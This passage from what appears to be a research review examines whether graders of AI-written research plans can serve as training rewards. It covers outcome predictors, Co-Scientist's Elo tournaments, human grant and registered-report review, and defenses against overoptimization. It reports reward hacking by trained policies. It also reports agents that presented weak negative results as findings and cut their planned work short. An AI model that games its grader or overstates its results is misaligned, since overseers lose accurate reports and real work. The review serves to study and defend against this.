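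Even with the full correction, experts had overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones. The most likely explanation is that novelty, ambitious experiments and other features that usually accompany good ideas were less reliable signs of quality in text from a language model. This would be a problem for anyone who trained a policy on these grades, but it arose here even though no policy had been trained on them.

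### Predicting results from the text

A model trained on past results might predict how research ideas turn out better than experts' scores do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper. A model receives descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and predicts which one did better on more benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

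| Predictor | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | all test pairs | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | all test pairs | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | the same 45 pairs | 64.4% |

Both versions of GPT-4.1 could look up earlier papers. Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models they tried as no better than random guessing, but they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score about 25% under this rule, so the 51.9% score may reflect some ability. The experts' result is also uncertain, because with 45 pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

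Still, the experts did badly even though they were working in their own research areas. On pairs where the more mathematically complex idea was the weaker one, complexity often misled them, while the fine-tuned model did better. This is a reason for caution about the expert predictions in Goel and colleagues' study, where most experts predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better research. However, those experts had 45 minutes for each comparison, while the experts here averaged 9 minutes per prediction.

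The test closest to plan grading used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, including ideas from an AI agent. The fine-tuned system was 63.6% accurate, which is better than a coin flip, but 35 ideas are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, which reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. They included pairs from different papers, whereas Wen and colleagues compared methods only within a paper. Methods from different papers can differ in model size or training data, so the predictor may partly be learning which team had the stronger setup. They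 also kept only pairs whose scores were at least 0.8 standard deviations apart. Eight plans that one policy writes for the same goal would often be closer in quality than that, and so harder to rank.

Both groups see such predictors as a way to filter ideas, and Wen and colleagues also suggest using theirs as a reward for training idea generators. They checked that their predictor did not depend heavily on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect, and the predictor had only a slight bias toward longer descriptions. But they ran these checks on ideas that nobody had optimized against the predictor. Experiments on other written answers have shown that a grader can be accurate before training and still fail once a policy learns to exploit it.

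When Mule and colleagues trained a predictor using reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for correct predictions, the model repeatedly hacked the reward and gave incomplete reasoning. They fixed this by first training it on examples of good reasoning. The resulting model explained its predictions but was less accurate (71.35%) than the one that gave only a verdict. Wen and colleagues found a larger gap: GPT-4.1 was 48% accurate when trained on its own explanations, compared with 77% when trained on outcomes alone. Developers who want a grader that experts can question may have to accept less accurate predictions.

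Predicted success would be the wrong reward even with a perfect predictor, if the aim is to learn from the study. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives one of two methods a 90% chance of beating the other. Comparing them can then provide at most 0.47 bits of information about which is better, while a comparison equally likely to go either way can provide up to 1 bit. A policy trained on this reward would tend to propose safe studies whose results people could already guess.

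Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested whether a judge can recognize the benefit of having done the experiments. Their blind comparison covered 26 pairs, each with an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been real improvements, since nobody ran them, but the judge could not reliably tell from the text which ideas had held up when tested.

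### A system that ranks its own hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist shows what happens to grades when a system keeps selecting on them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.0, that propose, criticize and rank scientific hypotheses and research proposals. A ranking agent compares proposals in pairs, often after a simulated debate, and turns the results into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, players gain points by winning and lose them by losing. In its standard form,

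chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200, and one rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Another agent develops new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones, and these also enter the tournament. The system also adds recurring criticisms to its agents' instructions.

Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal parts and tracked the ratings over 203 research goals. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten kept rising as the system used more computing time, with no sign of leveling off. They present this as evidence that the hypotheses improved, although they note that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". The rising ratings show that later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones when the system's own judge compared them, but the ratings would also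 rise if the system were learning to produce hypotheses that the judge overrates.

The researchers say that the system does not directly optimize the rating. But the same judge decides which hypotheses the system develops further, so the judge's mistakes can accumulate over many rounds. The researchers also tested a related component, the agent that reviews hypotheses, on difficult science questions with known answers. With a smaller Gemini model, its reviews had an AUC of 0.651, where guessing would give 0.5. The agent also gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

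Human experts checked the output for only 11 of the 203 goals. They compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. On average they preferred it slightly, ranking it 2.36 out of 4 (1 is best), where random ordering would give 2.5. Their preferences roughly matched the Elo ratings, but comparing four systems is much easier than telling one system's best hypotheses from its mediocre ones. Four language models also ranked Co-Scientist first on 15 goals, but like the experts, they read only the text.

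Laboratory tests covered even fewer hypotheses.

| Laboratory test | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia | 3 inhibited leukemia cells |
| 3 drugs with no earlier evidence for this use | 1 inhibited several types of leukemia cell |
| 7 drug combinations, in two types of leukemia cell | 5 worked synergistically in one type, 3 in the other and 2 in both |
| 3 targets for treating liver fibrosis | drugs for 2 of them reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue |

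In another project, on antimicrobial resistance, the system's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that the collaborating researchers had not yet published. The liver and bacterial projects led to separate journal papers in 2025.

These results show that some highly ranked hypotheses were good. They are little evidence that higher-rated hypotheses are better, because nobody tested low-rated ones for comparison. Experts also chose which candidates to test in the laboratory. For the first group of leukemia drugs, oncologists picked five from the system's top thirty, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as the tournament rankings. A fair test would compare random samples of high-rated and low-rated hypotheses in the laboratory.

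### Agents that carried out their own studies

A good plan can also fail because of who carries it out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers behind the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

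The agents' early plans were reasonable. Both reviewers said the candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, having tried only one. A plan grader would probably have given it credit for all three.

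The agents' use of AI reviewers also shows how a team can misuse a grader without training on it. Their internal reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than fixing the flawed experiments. A more lenient external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

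Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs and code. The agents abandoned their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. So the research failed in these cases without any sign that the agents had tried to deceive a grader.

Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced similar failures. Nobody graded the initial plans, so the study doesn't measure how well such grades would have predicted the results. It does suggest that an agent's study may fail for reasons other than its plan.

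### Separating optimization from poor grading

When Si and colleagues had their 43 ideas carried out, the grades failed to predict the results. To show that optimization caused such a failure, researchers would also have to vary how much the plans were optimized, because a grader that was always poor can produce the same weak correlation between grades and results as one that a policy has learned to exploit.

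To tell overoptimization from a grader that was poor from the start, researchers could test plans from several checkpoints of the same training run. They would assign the plans at random to people who carry them out without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If results improved at first and then got worse while grades kept rising, that would be strong evidence of overoptimization. If results stayed flat throughout, the grader probably never measured much of value. A simpler version, which requires no training, would compare plans drawn at random from one model with its highest-graded plan out of 16 and its highest-graded out of 1,000.

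Such an experiment would be expensive. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each review, which comes to about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At those rates, testing 24 plans from each of three checkpoints would cost around $207,000 and take about 7,400 hours. Even 72 plans might be too few, since 43 ideas were not enough to confirm a difference of 0.66 points in effectiveness between the human and AI groups. Using AI agents to carry out the plans would be cheaper, but failures like those Kirgis and colleagues saw could hide real differences between the plans.

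## How human reviewers have judged study plans

Scientists have graded one another's plans for decades, and they usually carry out the plans that reviewers approve. The fullest records come from grant applications and registered reports. A third source of evidence is preregistrations, which are plans that researchers post publicly before they see the data, usually without any review of the design.

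### The two stages of a registered report

The journal *Cortex* launched the Registered Reports format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). At Stage 1, authors submit an introduction, any preliminary evidence, and their methods and analysis plan. If the editor and reviewers decide that the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal accepts it in principle. Authors may then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, though they can add exploratory analyses. At Stage 2, reviewers check whether the authors did the work as proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

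Stage 1 reviewers can also suggest fixes for a plan's weaknesses while there is still time to use them, whereas a training grader returns only a number. One researcher stresses the advantage of getting suggestions this early in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

Expert review of a study plan before the data exist can miss errors. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report on grant review. The researchers expected particular research areas to differ in how much reviewers disagree, but in the protocol that passed Stage 1 they predicted only that there would be differences. Their statistical model compared each area with a leftover "other" category, so it did not directly test the differences they had in mind. The script also reversed the nesting of applications,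 programs and funders. The researchers corrected the script, which they say did not materially change their conclusions, and added the missing comparisons afterward.

A study design can also pass review and still leave its question largely unanswered. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, a registered report, describes its own results as "uninformative", although its pilot had produced compelling results that matched the predictions.

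### Tests that don't depend on the hypothesis

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. The Center for Open Science's rules for registered reports therefore call for outcome-neutral tests, such as positive controls, which check that the experiment works whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a team thinks a new training method has a 50% chance of working, and there is a 40% chance that its benchmark is too noisy or too easy to show any improvement. If the benchmark is sound, the study has a 90% chance of a positive result if the method works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the benchmark is faulty, the chance is 5% either way. A null result then lowers the team's belief that the method works only from 50% to 32%.

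Now the team adds a positive control, a model trained with a method already known to help by about the same amount. If the benchmark detects that improvement, a null result for the new method lowers the team's belief in it to about 0.10. Otherwise, the team knows to ignore the null result. If the control always reveals a faulty benchmark, adding it raises the expected information gain from 0.25 to 0.37 bits.

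Reviewers who ask for such a control are therefore asking about informativeness directly, but only about part of it. The earlier plan, which had many signs of rigor but no equal-training control, could easily pass this test. Its benchmark would show an improvement, but the team still couldn't tell whether the method or the longer training had caused it.

A plan grader can check that a plan includes a positive control suited to the question, but nobody knows whether the control works until someone runs the experiment. A policy could therefore earn credit for a control that would fail.

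### What registered reports find, and how reviewers rate them

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

These shares limit how much a reader can learn from whether a paper supports its hypothesis. If 96% of papers do, the result carries at most 0.24 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.99 bits if 44% do. But studies too small to detect an effect also produce null results, so a lower share of positive results doesn't by itself show that the designs were better.

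Authors also choose whether to use the format. They may use it for hypotheses they doubt, such as contested findings they want to replicate, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format itself had no effect. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites two studies that grouped registered reports with other preregistered work and found smaller gaps. In one, the share of positive results was 64% for the preregistered group and 79% for other papers. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%.

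Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues looked at quality instead, in the study that the Center for Open Science describes. They recruited 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. Half the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time. Each reviewer rated one registered report and one matched article, in random order. Reviewers read the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods of each paper's last study and gave eight ratings before they saw any results. They gave eleven more as they read the rest.

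Registered reports had higher average ratings than ordinary articles on all 19 criteria. They scored substantially higher on the rigor of the methods and analysis and on overall quality, but only slightly higher on the novelty of the question, where the estimates were also compatible with a small advantage for ordinary articles.

Nobody assigned studies to the format at random, and Errington describes the causal inference as less certain than in a randomized trial. Matching on lead authors helps rule out the possibility that better researchers wrote the registered reports, but the same researchers might save the format for their most careful projects. The sample contains only published papers, so it leaves out unfinished studies and plans that failed at Stage 1. Errington also works for the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. The ratings are judgments of papers and don't show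 whether the findings held up in later studies.

### Commitments that leave the main choices open

A preregistration can prevent p-hacking only if it fixes the researchers' choices in advance. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 preregistrations on 29 such choices. A plan scored 0 on a choice it left open, 1 on one it partly restricted, 2 on one it fixed precisely, and 3 if it also ruled out any alternative.

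Of these plans, 53 used a format with little guidance and 52 used a form with 26 questions and detailed instructions. The median plan averaged 0.57 in the first group and 0.81 in the second, and the best plan averaged 1.47. The table gives the share of plans that left certain choices completely open.

| Choice | Little guidance | 26-question form |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for drawing conclusions, such as the significance threshold | 85% | 2% |
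| How to handle missing data | 81% | 29% |
| How to identify and treat outliers | 85% | 58% |
| What to do if statistical assumptions fail | 96% | 85% |
| Estimation method and software | 96% | 90% |

The longer form helped most where it had a specific question. It had no questions about failed assumptions, estimation methods or software, and most authors left those choices open. Many answers to the questions it did include were incomplete. Almost every author who used the longer form wrote something about the criteria for drawing conclusions, but only about 10% specified them precisely. Rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content have a similar problem, since authors can fill in every heading and still leave themselves room to choose later.

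The Center for Open Science also reviewed plans submitted on the longer form and offered 1,000 prizes of $1,000. Its reviewers checked whether authors had answered all the questions, but did not judge the quality of the research. A plan grader that responds mainly to completeness performs much the same check.

Two coders scored each preregistration and counted its hypotheses, but they agreed on the count only 14% of the time. If trained readers can't agree on how many hypotheses a plan contains, a grader will have trouble judging whether the plan's results could distinguish between those hypotheses.

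The scores make the plans look somewhat worse than they were. For a few choices, a plan could score only 0 or 3, and every plan scored 0 on three of them because none explicitly ruled out alternatives. Authors may have thought that a preregistration already implied they wouldn't use any. Researchers chose their own format, so those who wanted flexibility may have preferred the one with less guidance. A specific plan also isn't necessarily informative, because authors can specify every step of an analysis that lacks the decisive control.

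*Preregistration in practice* reports that Toth and colleagues found a rationale for the sample size in 72% of preregistered studies and 29% of others, but studies with a rationale did not have larger samples. This suggests that authors can meet a formal requirement without improving the design.

Researchers also depart from their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a study of clinical trials in which only 13% reported outcomes completely consistent with their registration. Most left out registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of psychology experiments with public protocols, 40% of the published reports omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome measure. The missing outcomes were more likely to be negative.

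These figures are old, and they come from studies without a Stage 2 review. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* (2024) points out that departures from the plan are easier to spot in a registered report, because the same process covers both the plan and the finished paper. For ordinary preregistrations, a reader has to find the plan and compare it with the paper. A grade for the plan alone does not measure whether researchers will follow it.

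### How much grant reviewers agree

Grant reviewers have to rank plans against one another, which is closer to what a training grader does. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers score and critique the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in converting the number of weaknesses into a score, but the conversion varied between reviewers.

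All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably similar in quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, show that such similarity can make reviewers look less reliable. They used scores for 72 applications to another biomedical program, each with three reviewers. Over the full set, they estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. For only the best applications, less than a fifth of the total, the estimate could easily fall to zero. The "no agreement" result therefore probably applies to choices among good applications and not to grant review in general.

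Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Hesselberg and colleagues used 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders to estimate r, the reliability of a single reviewer's score, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Averaging the scores of the three to five reviewers that a typical application received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 reviewers at the funder with the most reliable reviewers and 14 at the one with the least reliable. An audit of AI plans by human experts would need a similar number of reviewers.

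Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly or leniently, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so calibrating reviewers would help little.

Reviewers may be better at rejecting weak plans than at choosing among strong ones, though the evidence is ambiguous. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications and 33–35% of the time for the best. But fundable scores ran only from 1.0 to 1.9, while unfundable scores ran from 2.0 to 5.0. A small difference in scores could therefore make two reviewers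 disagree about funding a strong application, while they could differ widely about a weak one and both reject it. The reviewers' scores differed more for the weaker applications.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) reports that reviewers for a large European fellowship and training program, who almost always worked in groups of three, agreed closely even before they met. The researchers think this may be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely even if they don't rank the proposals reliably, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the low reliability found elsewhere.

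Human reviewers disagree, and applicants seldom know exactly who will score their proposal, so applicants gain little by learning one reviewer's quirks. A single language model that grades every plan during training may be much more consistent, but its quirks are the same for every plan, so a policy can learn them.

### Whether grant scores predict results

Reviewers' average scores can predict which projects succeed even when individual reviewers disagree. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that scores did predict success. NIH scores are percentiles, and lower is better. Scores about 10 points worse were associated with roughly 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar records. The relationship barely changed when the researchers also controlled for earlier NIH grants to account for skill at writing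 proposals.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds worse ones. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

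The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Even in Fang and colleagues' restricted group, a score 10 percentile points better predicted almost 100 more citations, a large difference when the median grant had about 128. But citations vary so much between grants that this average difference helps little in choosing between two particular grants. Scores seemed most useful at the very top, where Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest.

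A weak correlation can still be useful for training a policy, because updates draw on thousands of grades, so random errors can average out and leave a small push toward better plans. Systematic errors don't average out, however, and a large dataset of past grants can't show how they would grow if applicants trained against the scores. The plans that one policy writes for a goal also probably differ little in quality, which puts them closer to the narrow range that Fang and colleagues studied.

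Citations are also a poor proxy for informativeness. A weak study in a fashionable field may attract more citations than a study that decisively rules out an unpopular hypothesis. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, so the data can't show how many good plans the reviewers turned down.

### How far the comparison reaches

Human researchers have incentives that a policy in training lacks unless its developers add them to the reward. Someone who writes a registered report has to spend months or years carrying out the plan, which discourages proposing an unnecessary experiment or a control that will probably fail. Even the $1,000 preregistration prizes went only to researchers who finished and published their studies. Researchers also have reputations to protect, and the colleagues who review one proposal may well see the next.

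People also get few chances to learn what reviewers overrate. A scientist might submit a few dozen proposals in a career, to changing panels, and wait months for each score. One pass of Goel and colleagues' training includes about 55,000 plans, more than half the number of grants that Fang and colleagues analyzed from 29 years of NIH funding, and each grade feeds into training right away.

Human reviewers probably have the same difficulties reading AI plans as human ones, since those difficulties arise even when authors intend to do the work. The apparent success of registered reports carries over less well to AI plans, because Stage 2 review and the cost of running the study help keep authors honest. None of these studies varied how hard authors optimized for a score, so they can't show where quality would start to fall. A closer human equivalent would be a funder that let applicants submit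 thousands of drafts, scored each one immediately, and paid them for the score without expecting any research.

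## Tests of changes to the grader and to training

A funder with that problem could close the competition sooner, rewrite the scoring criteria or change how reviewers score. Developers who train on plan grades can make the same changes, or reward something other than a grade. On research plans, researchers have tested only a few changes, such as a word limit, a KL penalty and separate sources for questions and criteria. They have tested the other changes on other kinds of text, such as medical answers, research reports, fiction and mathematics.

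How well a defense would carry over to plans depends largely on which failure it addresses. Some defenses make a grader's errors harder to exploit, while others add criteria the grader lacks.

### Stopping before quality falls

The simplest defense is to stop training when quality peaks, but the training grader's score can't be used to find the peak. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or very near the final checkpoint. A stronger held-out grader can help find the peak, but developers of the strongest models may not have one.

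Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second grader, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes how probable the same policy finds those answers when it can't see the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

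A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric. If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the score from the three held-out graders at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak. With the weak training grader, the gap peaked partway through and then leveled off or reversed, while with the strong one it kept closing until the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the researchers ruled out answer length as the explanation.

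An error of 100 steps could matter a great deal when training a model to write plans. The best checkpoint of Goel and colleagues' policy was at step 100, so a similar error could mean keeping the untrained model or training for twice as long as intended, although steps aren't directly comparable between studies.

The gap also can't detect missing criteria, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap was still closing at the final checkpoint, even though held-out models without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training. The gap would also be less informative in a system like PaperGym, because self-distillation from a copy of the policy that sees the rubric is close to training on the gap directly.

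### Removing criteria at random

A rubric that never changes gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They grade all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable.

On average, dropping criteria changes only the scale of an answer's lead over its group, but it adds noise, especially when the lead depends on one criterion. Suppose each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped at each step. One plan beats its group's average by 0.8 on a single criterion, another beats it by 0.2 on each of four, and both match the group on the rest. Both leads then average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first plan and 0.2 for the second. The extra noise should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy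 one criterion, although Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' answers during training on medical and science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out grader, scored their answers to separate questions. The table gives Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
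|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak and did little to raise the peak. In science, the 8B policy's held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than dropout achieved late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training. Rates of 30–50% worked best in most settings. On medical questions, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping nothing, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what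 makes an answer good.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved held-out scores further at every model size.

In a plan, a decisive control may satisfy only one criterion, so dropout would make the reward for including it as noisy as the reward for a trick. Results are mixed for the kinds of criteria closest to study design. In science, dropping half the criteria raised the share of comparison criteria that the 8B policy met at step 600 from 41.9% to 55.9%, and the share of criteria about limitations from 52.4% to 64.8%. Both shares fell slightly for the 4B policy. Each setting had only one training run.

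### Rewriting the reward during training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) add criteria while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest reports on a question and writes new criteria. Some reward strengths the rubric had missed, and others penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores. The system keeps the new criteria on which the reports' scores vary most.

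Adding criteria raised average benchmark scores by up to 2 points over a fixed rubric, and the advantage grew during training. The method also worked without a model stronger than the policy. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 59.6 with GPT models as the grader and criterion writer, and to 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, in both roles. However, Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark scores, so training with added criteria still needs an outside check.

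The system deletes any new criterion on which every report gets the same score, which could cause problems if it were used with plans. If all the plans for a goal lack an equal-training control, a new criterion requiring one would be deleted before any plan could earn credit for it. Only criteria written before training are exempt from deletion. Favoring criteria with high variance can also lower the held-out score. When Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a method that gives such criteria more weight, the score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. They suspect that the method concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

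In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues had a model derive new criteria from eight pairwise comparisons of answers. Policies trained with these criteria scored higher on a fixed test rubric than policies trained on human-written rubrics alone or on a single overall score from a language model. Here too, a flaw that every answer shares would be easy to miss, because comparisons show only how answers differ.

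*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the criteria alone isn't enough. If the grader still scores on a continuous scale, an answer with unsupported statistics may keep a high score even after the rubric gains a criterion against them. A separate penalty would lower the score more reliably. Every five training steps, an AI agent in the system examines recent answers and scores and can propose changes to the criteria, the scoring method or how scores combine. The system tests each proposal on the same saved answers and adopts it only if it fixes the problem without disrupting scores that were already sound.

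They then counted answers that showed reward-hacking patterns they had defined in advance.

| Reward | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubrics, two methods | 13.8–14.7% | 7.4–8.5% |
| DR Tulu's evolving criteria | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% |

In roleplay, evolving criteria alone led to more hacking than fixed rubrics did. Limiting EvoRS to changes in criteria also lowered its roleplay quality score from 65.7 to 61.2, close to the untrained policy's 60.9. Training with its final reward system from the start gave a score of 60.6, which suggests that developers can't simply reuse a reward that worked well at the end of an earlier run. The audit would miss any kind of hacking that the researchers had not defined.

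### Repairing the rubric before training

Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric must above all distinguish very good answers from one another. In their model, the quality of answers before training is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training maximizes the grade minus β times the KL divergence. The trained policy then weights each answer by e^(grade ÷ β), so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

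At β = 0.1, training with a perfect grader raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. If the grader ranks the worst 30% of answers in reverse order, the result is almost the same, because the trained policy hardly ever writes those answers. If it instead reverses the best 30%, average quality reaches only 0.78. Lowering β to 0.02 then reduces quality to 0.72, whereas with a perfect grader it would raise quality to 0.98.

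To make a rubric more accurate for the best answers, GPT-4.1 compares two high-scoring answers from strong models, identifies what distinguishes them and revises the rubric to reflect the difference. On pairs of strong answers, rubrics refined with four such pairs agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9–49.2% of the time, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. In long training runs on health and finance questions, quality peaked early and fell quickly with the original rubrics, but declined much later with the refined ones.

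GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so its blind spots could have made the improvement look larger. Scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, which is harder to explain as GPT-4.1 agreeing with itself. However, the method used answers from models stronger than the policy, and developers of the most capable plan writers may have no stronger model to use.

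*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find exploits before the policy learns them. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and important. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle can repeat up to seven times.

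On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics favored the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 70.1% for rubrics taken straight from a model. The figure was 71.7% when possible defects were described but no defective answer was written. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track quality against reward through long training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

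This seems the most promising of the rubric repairs for research plans. An attacker could write a plan like the earlier one, which had no equal-training control, and name the omission. The judge would then only have to decide whether the omission would ruin the study, without having to find it first. If the judge wrongly thought it harmless, the rubric would stay unchanged.

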